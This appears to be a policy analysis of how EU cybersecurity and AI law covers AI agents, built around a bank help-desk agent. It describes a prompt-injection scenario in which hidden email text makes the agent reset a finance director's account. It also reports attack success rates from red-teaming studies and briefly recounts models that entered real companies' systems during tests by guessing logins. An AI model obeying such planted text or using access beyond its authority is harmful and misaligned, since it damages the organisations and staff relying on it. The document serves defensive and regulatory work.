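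The larger change is in enforcement, where the AI Office has been able since August to ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Incidents soon raised doubts about how far that power goes. In September, Google said a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test after guessing login details it treated as part of the exercise (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Anthropic and OpenAI had reported similar incidents.

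Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the AI Act is product legislation, with duties that depend on "placing on the market" or "putting into service". It is therefore unclear how the AI Office can use its powers over a model that was still in testing when it affected real systems. The Commission responds that the duties for the most advanced models apply throughout the models' lives, starting with the first large training run. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such hacks, while lawyers dispute the Act's reach. If the Office or a court decides that the Act does not cover models in testing, supporters of new legislation will have much better evidence than they do now.

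### What the Commission has proposed

The Digital Omnibus is a pair of proposals from 19 November 2025 that would amend several EU digital laws. It is meant to cut companies' administrative burden by 25%, and by 35% for small and medium-sized companies, by 2029. It would delay the high-risk duties, widen permission to use sensitive data when checking AI for bias, and create a single entry point for incident reports. None of the changes that Nannini and colleagues describe is specific to agents.

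The Commission originally wanted to delay the high-risk duties until it had declared that enough standards were ready. Nannini and colleagues warned that it might make that declaration while the standards still did not cover agents that delegate to each other, build up memory across sessions or connect to new tools by themselves. Fixed dates remove the Commission's discretion, but agent makers' duties can still begin before the standards cover these behaviours.

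The European Commission's proposals of 20 January 2026 would amend NIS2 and replace the Cybersecurity Act, the law that sets ENISA's mandate and the EU's certification schemes. The Commission's *EU cybersecurity policies* describes simpler rules on which country supervises a company, easier collection of data on ransomware, and a stronger coordinating role for ENISA. The new Cybersecurity Act would also reduce risks from technology suppliers outside the EU that raise security concerns. This could eventually affect which company's model the provider may rent, but not what an agent may do inside a bank. The description does not mention agents.

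The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (7 July 2026) comes closest to answering Nannini and colleagues directly. It says that the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act, NIS2 and DORA form a framework that, "if implemented effectively, is robust to technological and threat developments". The Commission plans a European capacity to evaluate AI models in 2027. It also wants a platform for testing AI in cyber defence and a blueprint for giving European organisations access to advanced models, both by the end of 2026. The blueprint will create no new duties for developers.

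The plan's introduction and its proposals on frontier AI (the most advanced models) do not mention AI agents, and neither does the Commission's online summary, *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*. The plan is mostly about attackers who use AI and defenders who could use it. It also promises that ENISA will publish and maintain guidance on using available AI models and systems securely, which might help with agents.

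For people who want new law, the Commission has moved backwards on liability. In October 2025 it withdrew its proposal for an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by AI. A study for the European Parliament had recommended a regulation that would make operators of high-risk AI liable without proof of fault. Even that regulation would not have covered the support agent, because it is not high-risk.

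### Proposals from outside the Commission

In *When AI Agents Attack*, written for the think tank Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) argue that Europe has enough regulation but that it fits AI agents badly because it was "built for human operators and static software". Their opening example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026. Within days it had more than 1.5 million agent accounts, with about 17,000 people behind them. A badly configured database then exposed 1.5 million access tokens, the digital keys that let software log in. Existing security rules already deal with badly configured databases, but Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that it becomes much harder to establish who is responsible when so few people operate so many agents.

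They want the EU to adopt a strategy for monitoring agents in real time, invest in AI defences and reduce its dependence on advanced American models. As an example of that dependence, they describe a US export-control order that required Anthropic to suspend two models for all foreign nationals, which in practice disabled them for every customer. A bank whose help desk relied on one of those models would have lost its agent overnight for reasons unrelated to its own security. They propose policy and investment more than amendments to particular articles, and much of the paper concerns agents that attack from outside. The paper therefore supports the diagnosis of Nannini and colleagues better than it supports any specific change to NIS2 or DORA.

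The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, focused on the technical standards for the AI Act. According to Nannini and colleagues, it concluded that these standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Because companies will rely on the standards to show compliance, this would weaken duties that look adequate in the Act itself. *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* also proposes modest changes. It calls for standards that take agents into account, and for AI Office guidance to developers of the most capable models, whose duties already apply but remain vague. Neither requires Parliament to pass a new law.

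Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that the AI Office already has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, money and expertise. He also wants clearer rules with fines that deter companies.

### The case for leaving the laws alone

Defenders of the existing laws argue that technology-neutral wording lets the AI Act, like NIS2 and DORA, cover technology developed after it was written. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, when few companies had heard of AI agents, but legislators defined an AI system so broadly that, as Nannini and colleagues concede, an agent meets every part of the definition. Authorities can then explain how the general wording applies. Spain's data protection authority did this in February 2026 with 71 pages on agents under the GDPR, which did not have to be amended first.

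The history of the AI Act also contains a counterexample. The 2021 proposal's broad definition covered systems built with general-purpose models but placed no duties on the models' developers, so legislators had to add a chapter on those models during the negotiations. Neutral wording is easier to apply to a new kind of system than to a new kind of company, which is why the position of tool suppliers and small web-service firms is harder to resolve by interpretation.

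EU policy is also moving towards fewer rules. The Omnibus is an attempt to reduce the layers of regulation, and a separate law on agents would add another to the ten or more that Nannini and colleagues already list. A company that struggles to find out which laws apply to its agent would probably gain more from common definitions and one place to report incidents than from another law. This argument is strongest for large, regulated companies, which already have many duties, and doesn't address the customers of companies that have almost none.

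The most practical objection is timing. The Commission proposed NIS2 in December 2020, the EU adopted it two years later, and Ireland's government published its bill to implement it only this month. An amendment that took as long would reach some companies in the early 2030s. Agents may work quite differently by then, and a rule that required, say, a person to approve each tool call could make little sense. The ETSI group writing the Cyber Resilience Act standard for browsers left out browsers with built-in agents for a similar reason. Nannini and colleagues report that the group thought there was too little experience with the technology and that it was not stable enough to standardise.

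Legislators could reduce that risk by basing rules on what AI systems can do rather than how they are built. They might, for example, extend the security duty in Article 15 to any AI system that can change records or permissions in someone else's systems without a person's approval. Such a rule would cover the support agent but not a chatbot. It would also impose costs on many small companies with harmless agents, such as one that only updates a shared calendar, unless legislators exempted minor changes.

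The Commission could also act faster within NIS2 by amending Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 to add rules on tool permissions or agent memory. Those rules would bind the provider in the example without a new directive. They would not bind the 30-person firm, which would have the same duties only if EU or national law changed.

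## Can each action be traced to an accountable person?

The Commission would have less reason to amend Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 if its annex already ensured that someone was accountable for an agent's actions. All four frameworks have identity rules, and several explicitly cover software, which supports the view that the frameworks are sufficient. Critics reply that these rules exist to let an investigator trace a log entry to a person, and that an agent's log entries may identify only a program.

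### What the identity clauses require

The provider must follow section 11.5 of the annex to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024). The bank must follow Articles 20 and 21 of EU Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, the detailed risk-management standard under DORA. Control 5.16 of ISO 27001 and criteria CC6.1 to CC6.3 of SOC 2 address the same subject for certificates and audit reports, respectively.

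| Clause | People | Software | Shared accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 2024/2690, annex 11.5 (binds the provider) | Link each user's identity to a single person | Unique identity, with oversight | Only where necessary, approved and documented |
| Regulation 2024/1774, Articles 20 and 21 (bind the bank) | Unique account for each staff member, including suppliers' staff | Unique identification and authentication | Limit "to the extent possible" |
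| ISO control 5.16 (only the duty to manage identities is a requirement, the rest is advice) | One person per identity | Separate approval and independent oversight | Only where necessary, approved and documented |
| SOC 2, CC6.1 to CC6.3 (the details are advisory) | Register and authorise users before giving them credentials | Identify and authenticate software before it gets access | No rule |

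Section 11.5 requires the provider to set up unique identities for its systems and their users, and to "link the identity of users to a single person". Recital 10, much like ISO's definition, counts only legal and natural persons as users, so an agent counts as a system. The provider must give the agent its own identity and oversee that identity, but doesn't have to link it to a person. Recitals guide interpretation but aren't binding, so an authority could take a stricter view. Because a company is a legal person, recital 10 could also be read to mean that the "single person" behind a supplier's login is the supplier itself, which would be of little help to an investigator.

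The exception for shared accounts covers identities "assigned to multiple persons". The provider may permit one only if it is necessary for business or operational reasons, and must explicitly approve it, document it and include it in its risk management. The text does not mention logins shared by a technician and an agent, or by two programs. Read literally, the exception covers neither, and the rule on unique identities applies in full. The annex is stricter still on administrator accounts, where the provider must individualise privileges "to the highest extent possible". These accounts would include the login an agent uses to reset other people's accounts.

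DORA's standard treats the agent differently from the technician it replaced. When a technician at the provider did the resets, the bank had to give that technician a unique account and keep a record of the assignment even after the contract ended. The agent falls under the more general opening of Article 20, which requires the unique identification of "natural persons and systems", but the duty to keep records of assignments is in the rule on staff. The bank may therefore be able to trace an old account to a technician but not to an agent.

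Article 21 has the strongest wording on accountability. It requires users to be "identifiable for the actions performed in the ICT systems at all times". The limit on shared accounts applies only as far as possible, but this duty is unqualified, so a bank that tolerates a shared account still needs another way to establish who used it. The article does not define "user". If the term includes the branch manager who asked for a reset, the bank must be able to trace the reset to the manager, but if it covers only whoever logged in, the agent's name is enough.

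The annex and the ISO guidance treat shared identities almost identically, because the Commission based the annex on ISO 27001 and 27002, among other standards. The regulation requires managed service providers to do what ISO only recommends here. The guidance also recommends that each entity have only one identity within a given domain, according to The Art of Service's *ISO 27002:2022 5.16*, a paraphrase of the control. An agent that starts ten short-lived helpers would need ten more identities or a good reason for letting them share one. The previous edition, from 2013, had no guidance on non-human identities, as ISMS.online's *What Is the Purpose of Control 5.16?* points out. A company whose procedures date from that edition may have no written procedure that fits an agent.

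SOC 2 requires the least. Its points of focus cover software, but the AICPA's CC6 criteria don't restrict shared accounts or tie a login to one person. A company can include such a rule in its own controls, and the accountants will then test it. Otherwise, the report may not list an agent's use of a shared account as an exception.

### Three logs of the same reset

Suppose the branch manager, A. Visser, asks the support agent to reopen the account of a colleague, J. Meyer, and the agent does so at 14:02. The record in the bank's account system depends on the login the agent used.

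| Login | Entry in the log | What the entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | 14:02, helpdesk-service reset J. Meyer | Whether an agent, a technician or an overnight script did it, and who asked |
| Manager's login | 14:02, A. Visser reset J. Meyer | Whether Visser did it in person |
| Agent's own login | 14:02, support-agent reset J. Meyer | Who asked, and in which ticket |

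The shared account obviously doesn't show who acted, so an investigator will at least know to look further. They can compare the time of the action with the ticket system and the technicians' shifts, and will probably identify the person if those records still exist. Sharing the account conflicts with the annex's rule on unique identities, and the bank would struggle to show that it can identify its users at all times.

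The entry under the manager's login is more dangerous because it looks complete. Visser's one account belongs to one person, so a routine check of the account list would find nothing wrong. But the entry is false, or at best misleading, and if the reset turns out to be harmful, Visser has to prove that somebody else did it. Non-repudiation is the ability to show who did something, so that they cannot credibly deny it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, warns that agents running commands as the user undermine non-repudiation, and calls shared credentials a particular problem for financial transactions. Running agents under a user's account is common because it is convenient. A developer who starts a coding agent on a laptop usually lets it use their own account, with all of that account's access.

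An agent with its own login satisfies the clauses on systems in both EU regulations. The log still omits the manager, so the bank has to find the request elsewhere, such as in the ticket. If the login is a fixed key, an entry for "support-agent" shows only that somebody had the agent's key. NIST explains that anyone who obtains such a key can use it, and that keys often end up unprotected in configuration files and logs. Keys that expire within minutes reduce the problem, as do protocols that require the holder to prove that the key belongs to it by using a second secret that never leaves its machine.

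### How companies identify their agents

Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports an online survey of 228 IT and security professionals that the Cloud Security Alliance ran in January 2026. Asked how an agent's identity is typically represented when it acts, 52% chose an application or workload identity (a login for a piece of software), 43% a shared or generic service account, 36% a dedicated agent identity, and 31% a human user's identity. Respondents could choose several answers, and many organisations evidently use more than one method, so adding the 43% and 31% could overstate the share of organisations that identify agents poorly.

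In the survey, 32% of respondents said they could distinguish agents' actions from people's "very clearly". The most quoted result, that 68% cannot tell the two apart, counts everyone else, including respondents who could distinguish them fairly well, so it does not mean that two-thirds of companies have lost track of their agents. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to the context or person that initiated them, though only 25% agreed strongly. Both results can be true, since a company may be able to reconstruct a single incident with some effort and still be unable to separate agents from staff in its everyday logs.

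Aembit, which sells identity management for AI agents, commissioned and paid for the survey and wrote the questionnaire with the Alliance. The Alliance's analysts interpreted the results. In describing its method, the Alliance gives no response rate and does not explain how it found respondents. Even if the 228 respondents were a random sample, the figure for shared accounts would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, and people who answer a survey on agent security are probably not typical. About 18% said their organisation used no agents, so some answers may describe plans.

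A third of respondents did not know how often their organisation changed the credentials its agents use, and a further 9% said it did so rarely or never. This result is harder to attribute to the questionnaire. The annex requires a managed service provider to change credentials at set intervals, and a provider whose security staff do not know the interval will have difficulty showing that it complies.

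### How a token can name both the manager and the agent

The third log records the agent's name but not the manager's. A technical solution to this gap existed before today's agents. OAuth is a widely used standard that lets one program obtain limited access to another. A central server issues a token, a short piece of signed data, which the program presents with each request. In January 2020, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's technical standards, published *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* defines how a program can swap one token for another, including when it acts for somebody else.

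The exchange works as follows for the reset. Visser signs in to the help desk, and the server issues a token that names Visser as its subject, in a field called "sub". The software around the support agent sends this token to the server along with the agent's own token, and asks for a new one that works only for resets in the account system. The server checks both tokens and decides whether the agent may act for Visser. Visser's token can itself contain a field, "may_act", that names the agent as a permitted representative. If everything is in order, the server issues a token with this content:

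```
{
  "sub": "a.visser",
  "aud": "account-system",
  "scope": "reset-account",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
}
```

The outer "sub" field identifies the person whose authority the agent uses, and "act" (for actor) identifies the program making the request. The "aud" field limits the token to one system, and "scope" limits what it permits. The account system can check whether Visser may request a reset for Meyer and whether the agent may perform one, and can record both Visser and the agent in its log.

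The same method works when one agent calls another. If the support agent asks a second agent to check Meyer's identity, the second agent exchanges the token it received for one that it can use in the staff directory:

```
{
  "sub": "a.visser",
  "aud": "staff-directory",
  "scope": "read-staff-record",
  "act": {
    "sub": "identity-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outermost "act" identifies the agent acting now, and the one nested inside it identifies the agent that acted before. Visser remains the subject however long the chain becomes. An investigator can read the whole sequence from one token if the log keeps it.

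The inner entries are only a record, however. The standard requires the directory to base its decision on the subject and the current actor and disregard earlier actors, so it cannot use the nested field to refuse requests that began with an agent it does not trust. The standard also allows what it calls impersonation, where the new token leaves out "act" and gives the agent the manager's identity. The account system then cannot distinguish the agent from Visser, and the log is as misleading as if the agent had used Visser's password. Both versions comply with the standard, so the bank cannot tell which one it is getting from a statement that the provider "uses OAuth token exchange".

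Organisations also lack an agreed way to record delegation. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual proposal to the IETF, observes that the "act" field exists but that no consistent profile defines how to represent delegation across different kinds of token. Some systems put the agent in "sub" by convention, and others leave the reader to infer from context that an agent is involved. McGuinness, in *Standardize act across assertion grants and JWT access tokens*, accepts that this may work inside a single product but not between systems from different makers. The provider and the bank use systems from different makers, so the provider's server may issue a token with both names in it and the bank's account system may read only the first. The proposed profile is not an agreed standard, and the draft was due to expire on 1 November 2026 unless renewed.

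### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST wants to show companies how to combine such standards. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026), a concept paper for NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), sets out the idea. The NCCoE builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. The draft appeared on 5 February and was open for comment until 2 April.

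The project would cover how systems tell agents from people, how they grant agents rights, and how they link an agent to a particular user so that somebody remains accountable. It would also cover logs and the origin of an agent's prompts and data. OAuth is one of the candidate standards, partly because the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, already relies on it. Another is SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to running software. The paper concentrates on agents inside a company and sets aside, for now, agents from untrusted outside sources. The support agent is a borderline case for the project because it comes from outside the bank but works under contract.

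Much of the paper consists of questions that NIST considers open. NIST asks what information an agent's identity must contain, and whether that identity should be permanent or last only for one task. It also asks how an agent could convey the intent behind an action, and how to ensure non-repudiation while "binding back to human authorization". The provider could keep the name "support-agent" for years while changing the model, tools and instructions behind it, and the log would look the same.

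Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a conference session on 10 November, reports more than 600 formal responses. According to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project is still soliciting comments, now on a rolling basis, and the centre has published a summary of the responses on a new resource hub. There is no practice guide yet, and any guide would be voluntary.

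A blog post by Fisher and Galluzzo, who co-wrote the paper, draws on those comments and supports the middle view. They want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and rights, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it. They think existing standards provide the foundation, and that the most common failures, such as shared credentials and excessive access, are decades old.

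### When the named person could not have prevented the act

A log can identify the wrong person even when every field is correct. Suppose a clerk at the bank receives a supplier's email that will not open properly and forwards it to the help desk. A line of white text in the email tells the support agent to reset the finance director's account, and the agent does so. The provider has set up identity correctly, so the agent has its own login and the token names the clerk as subject and the agent as actor. The log records that the agent reset the account on behalf of the clerk, but the clerk never asked for the reset and could not see the instruction.

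A technician who fell for the same trick would have read the request, could have phoned the finance director, and would appear in the log. With the agent, the person in the log lent it some authority without knowing how it would use it. The people who could have prevented the reset are probably the engineers who let the tool work on any account, and their names are in the tool's design records, if anywhere. The attacker appears in neither the log nor those records. Neither the identity clauses nor ISO's advice on logging calls for a record of the text the agent had read.

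Two industry groups, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Better Identity Coalition, told NIST they want records that clearly separate what a human intended from what the agent did, according to Kotz in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. A token with "sub" and "act" does part of this. It separates the human from the agent, but it records only the permission, which may be much wider than the request. Limiting the token to the clerk's own account would bring the permission closer to the request and make the record more accurate.

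Having a person approve each sensitive action would put a human name beside the agent's, but Singapore's framework warns that people who approve many requests tend to stop reading them. NIST compares this to attacks in which criminals send someone login prompts until the person gets tired and accepts one. An approval given without reading the request doesn't show that anyone made a decision, and the manager who clicked had little more chance of preventing the reset than the clerk did.

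Naming an owner for each agent is more promising, provided that the owner has real power over it. CISA and its partners recommend treating every agent as a distinct identity with narrow privileges, according to Enterprise Security Tech. Surace, a commentator quoted by the site, also wants a human owner to approve what the agent may do, which systems it may access and what risks it may take. The owner would make these decisions before an incident, when a dangerous tool can still be removed. EU law has the beginnings of such a rule. Recital 26 of Regulation 2024/2690 suggests that an inventory of assets could list an owner for each one, and that companies should then also identify the person responsible for protecting it. For the support agent, that could be the head of the product team, who can change its permissions. If the provider instead lists a junior administrator who cannot, the person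 named has no control over the agent.

Companies disagree about who the accountable person should be. In Baron's survey, 28% of respondents held security or IT responsible when an agent does something unintended, 25% the developers and 18% the business or product owner, while 15% were unsure. Only 6% named the user who had set the agent to work. Few respondents would therefore hold a user like the clerk responsible, although the clerk is the only person the token identifies.

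NIS2 and DORA place their duties on organisations and their boards, so the provider answers to its authority and the bank to its supervisor, whether or not a log names the right employee. This is a good argument against the claim that an agent creates a legal vacuum, but it doesn't help the clerk in a disciplinary hearing, or the bank when it asks the provider to pay for the damage and the provider replies that its agent acted on a bank employee's authority. DORA's rule that users must be identifiable may require the bank to know who was behind a request, but it does not settle whose fault the reset was. The bank can protect itself with a contract that requires the provider to log the ticket, the requester, the agent's version and the text the agent had read before each reset, and to name an owner with the power to withdraw the tool.

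## Can access rules contain a manipulated agent?

A log that records the clerk, the agent and the text the agent had read helps the bank explain a bad reset afterwards. Access rules, which all four frameworks contain, are meant to prevent one. They let an actor through if it has permission, so they also let through a manipulated agent that uses its permission for somebody else's purposes.

When the support agent acts on the email that the clerk forwarded to the help desk, the reset passes every check, because none of them compares it with what the clerk wanted. The agent has a valid key to the bank's account system and permission to use the reset tool, which covers the finance director's account. The request has the right format and comes from the usual server. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, a name Norm Hardy gave it in 1988. It arises when a program uses its wide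 authority on behalf of someone who has less.

### What the access rules still achieve

Four access rules bear on the support agent, and the frameworks differ in how firmly they impose them.

| Rule | NIS2 annex (binds the provider) | DORA standard (binds the bank) | ISO/IEC 27001 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Required for access rights | Required, including for remote and emergency access | Control 8.2 restricts privileged access, and the rest is advice | The company must consider it (CC6.3) |
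| Segregation of duties | Required, for conflicting duties "where applicable" | Required, and covers combinations of rights that could get around controls | Control 5.3 | The company must consider it (CC6.3) |
| Multi-factor login | Where appropriate to the asset | Strong authentication for remote access, privileged access and critical systems | Control 8.5 requires secure login, and the method is advice | Advice |
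| Access reviews | At planned intervals | At least yearly, and every six months for critical or important functions | Control 5.18, with no interval | Advice |

Least privilege is the most useful of these rules because it works the same way whatever made the agent misbehave. If the agent's login has no access to the finance director's account, hidden text cannot give it access. But the rule is much weaker when a company gives an agent the same permissions as a technician. A technician may be allowed to reset any staff account because the provider trusts them to phone before resetting a senior one, so the technician's judgment is part of the limit. The agent gets the same permission without that judgment, and the provider can still argue that it has granted only what the task needs, since the task is resetting staff accounts.

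Segregation of duties relies on people having separate motives. If a payment needs two signatures, fraud requires two employees willing to risk their jobs, which is why ISO advises companies to consider collusion. Two agents can fail together without colluding, because the same hidden text may steer both. The rule still works if the second step is performed by a person, or by ordinary software that never reads the ticket. For example, the account system could send every temporary password to the employee's registered phone, whatever address the agent supplies.

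Multi-factor login protects the people who configure the agent, which is important because anyone who gets into an engineer's account could rewrite the agent's instructions. It does nothing about a manipulated agent, which has already logged in. It also relies on a person who holds the phone and notices an unexpected login prompt. The NIS2 annex requires the provider to block a user after a set number of failed logins, which stops people from guessing passwords. But a hidden instruction that fails does not count as a failed login, so the attacker can send another ticket.

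Access reviews are frequent enough to keep up with people changing jobs. They would also catch an agent that nobody uses any more, or a tool that an engineer added for a test and forgot to remove. But at 200 resets a day, the support agent would carry out about 25,000 between two half-yearly reviews. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, warned in June that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed", according to The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). More frequent reviews would not solve the problem, because reviewers check which rights an agent has, and the manipulated agent used only the rights it had been given.

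### How often attacks succeed

The best-known experiment, from January 2025, is described in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. CAISI staff tested an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models. They used AgentDojo, a test environment from ETH Zurich in which an agent does office tasks with simulated tools and some of the data it reads contains hostile instructions. The strongest existing attack in the test set succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the tasks to write new attacks for this model and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other settings, including banking, although they were not designed for them. A provider that tested its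 agent only with the standard attacks would have underestimated the success rate about sevenfold.

Models have improved a lot since then. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 leading models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no model withstood every attack. Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents that call business tools, the kind closest to the support agent, and 2.5% of the time against coding agents.

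Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to provoke. Few real attackers know that much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not study attackers who build up to their goal over several exchanges.

The competition also produced evidence on segregation of duties. Dziemian and colleagues tried the attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 on the other models, where between 44% and 81% of them worked. A provider that gives the second step to an agent from a different developer therefore gets much less independence than it would from a second employee. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that a model's general ability did not reliably predict its resistance, so a provider that buys the most capable model still needs to check how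 well it resists attacks.

In late 2026, the American developer Reflection AI reported results for much newer models in its *Beam Model Technical Report*. It tested 11 models that anyone can download against one fixed attack, a message in a tool's output that posed as the user. Over 949 attempts per model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 never carried out the attacker's goal, while Inkling 1T did so in 43.4% of attempts. When Reflection AI added a short instruction telling the agent to treat tool output as data, the rate fell to 1.1% for Inkling 1T and from 3.1% to 0.3% for the company's own model, Beam, with little effect on ordinary tasks. Any provider could add such an instruction in a few minutes, and has good reason to.

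That attack did not adapt to its target. The security firm Gray Swan also tested Beam with an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts in each scenario and learn as it went. Single attempts rarely succeeded, but in most scenarios the attacker could find one that worked. So the gap that CAISI measured in January 2025 between fixed and tailored attacks still exists, at lower success rates.

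Anthropic's recent models do better. Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder, and in Gray Swan's general test attackers succeeded in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, matched or beat it on every prompt injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), with one weakness, which Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) describes as text that staff paste in themselves. At a help desk, a technician who copies a ticket into the agent's chat window may expose the agent to an attack it would have resisted if it had fetched the ticket with a tool.

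### How small rates add up

An attacker who can send one ticket can send a hundred. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.5%, the lowest rate in the competition, the chance is still 39%.

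Three sets of published results show that real attempts are not independent. The last column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five harmful tasks (CAISI) | 57% | 80% after 25 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's test | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | 38%, 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |

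The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat. In all three tests the measured rate climbs more slowly than the formula predicts, probably because every attempt fails in some scenarios while an early attempt succeeds in others. The formula therefore overestimates the risk from a long series of attempts. But a provider that knows only the rate for a single attempt would still badly underestimate that risk, since one rate rose from 4.7% to 63% with repeated attempts.

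The setting matters as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that result does not show how the same model would perform in a graphical interface. A bank that asks its provider for a hijack rate should also ask how many attempts the testers made, whether they adapted their attacks, and whether the test resembled a help desk. The provider can also limit the number of attempts, for instance by holding new tickets from a sender whose earlier tickets contained instructions to the agent.

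### Limits outside the model

Reflection AI's added instruction still depends on the model obeying it, while a check in ordinary software works even if the model disobeys. For example, a reset tool that accepts only the account of the employee whose ticket is open would reject the finance director's account, even if the hidden text had manipulated the agent into requesting that reset.

Reflection AI uses limits of this kind on its model Beam, which runs a small vending business in the company's New York office, choosing stock, setting prices and dealing with suppliers. Andon Labs, which runs the trial with Reflection AI, enforces spending caps and human approval of bank transfers outside the model. Because those limits block some of what the model tries to do, the company records attempted actions as well as results. The provider could also record attempted actions and treat a refused reset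 of a senior account as an alarm, since it may be the only visible sign of an attack.

Strict limits also block legitimate work. If a branch manager asked the agent to reopen a colleague's account, the tool would reject the request because the manager doesn't own the account. The provider could let managers make requests for their own teams, but then an attacker who got hidden text into a manager's ticket could reach the whole team's accounts. Each exception makes the agent more convenient but also widens what it can do if manipulated.

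Short-lived permissions are the other common remedy. The DORA standard already requires the bank to grant privileged access only when someone needs it. Keys that expire within minutes protect against a thief who finds one later, but they do little against prompt injection, which happens while the agent is working on the ticket and the key is still valid. The permission also has to be limited in what it covers.

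A more thorough design keeps the hostile text away from whatever can act on it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026), a survey of 206 publications, lists a defence that uses one model to inspect and another to execute. At the help desk, the first model would read the ticket but have no tools, and could pass on only a ticket number and a problem chosen from a fixed list. The component that performs resets would never see the email. Dziemian and colleagues also recommend isolating untrusted input, because the same attacks worked on many models.

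Meta condensed much of this into its Agents Rule of Two in October 2025. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes input that outsiders can influence, it has access to sensitive systems or data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent.

The support agent has all three. To comply, the provider could have the agent prepare resets for a technician to carry out, or let it act alone only on requests from a web form with no free text. Even a company without security researchers can apply the rule easily, but it is a rule of thumb. An agent with only two of the properties can still do damage, for instance by deleting records on instructions in an email. A limit on each session also helps little if the agent's memory carries hostile text into the next one.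 None of the four frameworks contains the rule of two. The DORA standard comes closest, since it bars combinations of access rights that could allow someone to get around controls, but it does not count exposure to outsiders' text as part of such a combination.

### Dubai's paper on delegated authority

*Frontier and agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes what an agent may do from what its owner wants. The Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA), which supervises firms in Dubai's international financial centre, published the research paper in October with the Cambridge Digital Innovation and Regulation Initiative. The paper covers four dimensions of cyber resilience: speed, reach, authority and trust. On authority, the test is whether a firm controls intended outcomes as well as permitted actions.

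The chapter on authority covers capability, access and intended authority. For the support agent, capability is what the model could do with its tools, access is the set of accounts its login can reach, and intended authority is resetting an account for its rightful owner. Resetting the finance director's account was within the agent's access but outside its intended authority. Access rules only limit which accounts the agent can reach, so a firm that wants to control the outcome needs a further check, such as whether the ticket matches the account.

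The paper has no legal force, even in Dubai. The DFSA published it for research and discussion. It states that the paper is neither guidance nor policy and that the suggested safeguards do not signal supervisory requirements. In the foreword, DFSA chief executive Mark Steward writes that existing frameworks remain relevant, and leaves open whether firms and regulators must adapt how they apply and test them.

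### Human approval as a safeguard

The rule of two and BaFin's guidance both fall back on a person to approve risky actions. Most data on these approvals comes from coding agents, which prompt the user before running a command. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts.

That figure alone does not show that people approve carelessly, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of an agent's requests if nearly all were reasonable. How often people approve harmful requests matters more, and it can't be inferred from the overall approval rate. In the worst case, people would approve hostile requests as readily as others, and requiring approval would cut an attacker's success rate from 1% to 0.93%.

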